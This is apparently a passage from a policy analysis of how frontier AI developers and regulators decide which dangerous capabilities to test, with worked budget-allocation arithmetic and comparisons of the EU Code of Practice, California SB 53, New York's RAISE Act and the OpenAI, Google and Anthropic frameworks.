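Under pure concentration, the two near domains get 50 units each, and the developer has an 82% chance of finding a danger in either. Under an 80/20 split, they get 40 units each, which lowers the chance to 75%. The three far domains share the other 20 units, which gives a 21% chance in each. If q is the probability of danger in each far domain, the expected number of dangerous capabilities found is:

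concentration: 2 × 0.04 × 0.82 ≈ 0.066

80/20 split: (2 × 0.04 × 0.75) + (3 × q × 0.21) ≈ 0.06 + 0.62q

The split finds more if q is above about 0.95%. On the developer's estimate, q is only 0.13%, so concentration is slightly better. But q would be 0.95% if a sound estimate put the three far domains a factor of about five below their thresholds instead of eight. Overestimating the distances by a factor of about 1.6 is enough to make the split the better choice.

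The table shows how many dangerous capabilities each plan would find in 1,000 such rounds of testing.

| Sound estimate of the far domains' margin | Probability of danger in each | Concentration | 80/20 split | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.13% | 66 | 61 | 42 |
| 5.1 times | 0.95% | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| 4 times | 2.3% | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| 2.8 times | 6.7% | 66 | 101 | 140 |

If the developer has misjudged only one of the three far domains, the error has to be larger for the split to be better, about a factor of two. The split can also be better when the estimates are right on average but less certain than the developer thinks. With an eightfold margin, an uncertainty of 1.3 doublings is enough if the developer assumes one.

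The wider the estimated margin, the more the developer would have to overestimate it before the split became better. The overestimate would have to be by a factor of about three for a 16-fold margin and nearly 13 for a 64-fold margin. Severalfold errors are realistic, since AISI's estimate of how long a cyberattack task models could complete rose sevenfold when it gave them more tokens. A sevenfold overestimate would justify the split at an estimated margin of 8-fold or 16-fold, but not 64-fold.

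The halving rule is invented and may understate the value of baseline testing. In the 20-pair example, a screen using 1 unit found 90% of dangerous pairs, so 5 units would cover all five domains. The calculation also leaves out what the developer would learn from the baseline tests about where to spend the next budget. The case for the baseline is weaker if a missed danger in the far domains would do only a tenth as much harm, because the developer would then have to overestimate the eightfold margin by a factor of about three. Specialists are also not interchangeable, so moving 20 units of a biologist's time to persuasion would not produce 20 units of persuasion research.

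### The EU's four compulsory risks

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must assess four risks for every covered model:

- **CBRN.** The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
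- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, a company must run state-of-the-art evaluations before it puts the model on the EU market. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is longer than developers often have between the end of training and release. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the company has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model qualifies for lighter treatment.

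Companies can still concentrate their effort above this minimum, because the Code scales scrutiny to the risk and does not require them to repeat earlier work that remains valid. Between full assessments, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they have set in advance, for example by date or amount of training computation. If the results are worrying, the company must widen or deepen its assessment.

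Companies must also look for risks beyond the four. They begin by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. In making this list, companies must consider past incidents and near misses, what they have learned from monitoring released models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

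Companies then examine the nature and likely sources of each candidate risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Companies also consider how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. Each risk they identify this way needs its own scenarios, evaluations, and estimates of probability and severity. Companies must define measurable tiers of danger for the four named risks, but they may use other criteria for a further risk if tiers are unsuitable.

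This search makes up for some of the weakness of a fixed list, but it relies on the company's judgement. A company that has never tested for a risk may leave it off the list because it has little evidence that its models pose that risk. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks the company has already identified.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

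A model gets lighter treatment under the Code if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on cyber offence but not on CBRN.

The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

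- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

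If a model qualifies for lighter treatment on a risk, the company does not need an independent outside evaluation of that risk and does not have to give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still search for new risks and run its own evaluations, so the lighter treatment mainly reduces outside scrutiny.

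The Code requires more evidence than OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned and compressed models, because a company has to show similar scores before it can claim the lighter treatment. But a saturated benchmark can give two models equal scores even if one is far more capable. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Small increases could also build up, which Anthropic's former rule prevented. The definition allows a model that received lighter treatment to become the reference for the next one, as long as it meets the other conditions. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and people may still be using the newer model during that time.

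### California and New York

California's SB 53 does not list any tests that a developer must run. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

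- A model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

This covers less than the EU's four risks. A model that helps a human hacker plan an attack does not fit the second category, because a person is directing the attack. The law does not name manipulation. The closest offence it covers is theft by false pretence, a form of fraud, and only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight.

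Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Readers can compare those summaries with the law's three categories to see what the developer assessed.

New York's RAISE Act, which authorities will enforce from January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It therefore has the same gaps. A new state office will be able to demand additional reporting. *S10456*, a New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026, would also have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Those standards could include a list of domains that every developer must test.

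### What developers test in every model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires automated tests only in its three Tracked Categories. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers a wider range, including harmful manipulation and all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Google carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, but may exempt a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

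For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether capabilities have changed materially, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. Google may add lightweight tests in the risk domains, but its framework does not require them. A version that improved at one dangerous skill but not much in general could therefore go without a new test in that domain.

The table compares these practices with the legal requirements, using Anthropic's July 2026 policy for its column.

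| Domain | EU Code | California and New York | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Required | Covered | Automated tests on every covered model | Assessed before first release | Thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Required, as part of CBRN | Covered | Research, not routine testing | Assessed before first release | No threshold |
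| Cyberattack | Required | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Automated tests on every covered model | Assessed before first release | Tests, but no threshold |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | Required | Evading control | Automated tests for self-improvement; other tiers exploratory | Assessed before first release | Thresholds |
| Manipulation | Required | Not named | Mainly monitoring after release | Assessed before first release | No threshold |

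The government institutes do not fill every gap in the table. AISI's repeated tests of new models, including open-weight ones, provide the most consistent public record of cyberattack capabilities, but AISI has no power to make developers hand over unreleased models.

### OpenAI's case for monitoring manipulation

OpenAI argues that companies can best handle many manipulation risks through measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing a model beforehand. Its main example is influence operations, where this makes sense because the harm depends on how many accounts a campaign uses, how well it coordinates them and whom it reaches. A test of how persuasive a model is in one conversation measures none of these, whereas a company monitoring its own service might notice hundreds of accounts producing related messages.

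But developers can monitor a model only once people are using it, and they can't monitor copies that others run from published weights. Monitoring can also reveal attempts to manipulate people, but not how well those attempts work. Measuring that requires an experiment like the AISI and Oxford study that compared AI systems with debate champions. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable main defence against influence operations, but a poor substitute for testing how persuasive a model is.

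OpenAI's position is also hard to reconcile with the Code. Signatories must evaluate manipulation before release, estimate its probability and severity, and define measurable tiers for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such estimate or tiers. However, OpenAI calls the document a public summary of the framework it uses to comply with the Code, so the full version may include them.

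### Ways to build a baseline

A small screening test in every domain is the easiest minimum to justify. Using the figures from the 20-pair example, it would take 5% of the 100-unit budget. But it works only where a good screening test exists, and developers have the least reason to build one in a domain they have been neglecting.

Reserving a fixed share of the budget helps with this, because staff can use the money to write new tests. It also protects the far domains when a release date is close and managers want every specialist on the most urgent case. But a 20% share pays for few deep assessments. A developer that saved its 20 units each round could afford one every two and a half rounds. If it assessed the three far domains in turn and had a round every three months, each domain would wait almost two years between deep assessments. Capability that doubles every four months would grow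 about fiftyfold in that time, so the developer would still need screens in between.

Deep assessment of a few randomly chosen cases that the screen has cleared can reveal, over many rounds, how often the screen fails. It also discourages gaming if an outside body makes the selection, since the developer cannot know which cleared model will get a closer look. However, it is a poor way to search for dangerous models. In the 20-pair example, the screen clears an average of 14.6 pairs, including 0.2 dangerous ones. One random deep assessment would have only a 1.3% chance of finding a danger, so the developer would use about 3,800 units for each one it found.

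Expiry dates limit how long a developer can rely on an old result. The Code already sets a similar limit by requiring a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Six months is close to the 5.4 months calculated earlier for an eightfold margin, but far too long for a fourfold margin, where the result expired after 1.4 months. Companies therefore need earlier expiry dates in domains with narrow margins. The Code partly allows for this by requiring an earlier update if, for example, better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

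Public institutes could make all of these cheaper by testing several companies' models together. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, most of which was fixed. If five developers had shared that cost, each would have paid $380,000, plus the cost of extra participants. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them use joint forecasts to estimate how soon their models will reach the next tier.

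A shared programme would need more public staff. In a July 2025 statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted a separate team to follow frontier developments, because staff with constant urgent deadlines had no time for it. Such a team could look for dangers that no company has listed yet.

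Public testing would add most for nuclear weapons, because secrecy limits companies to a partial baseline of their own. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its example evaluation methods, which suggests companies can still run some tests. Government specialists could then compare the results with information the companies are not allowed to see.
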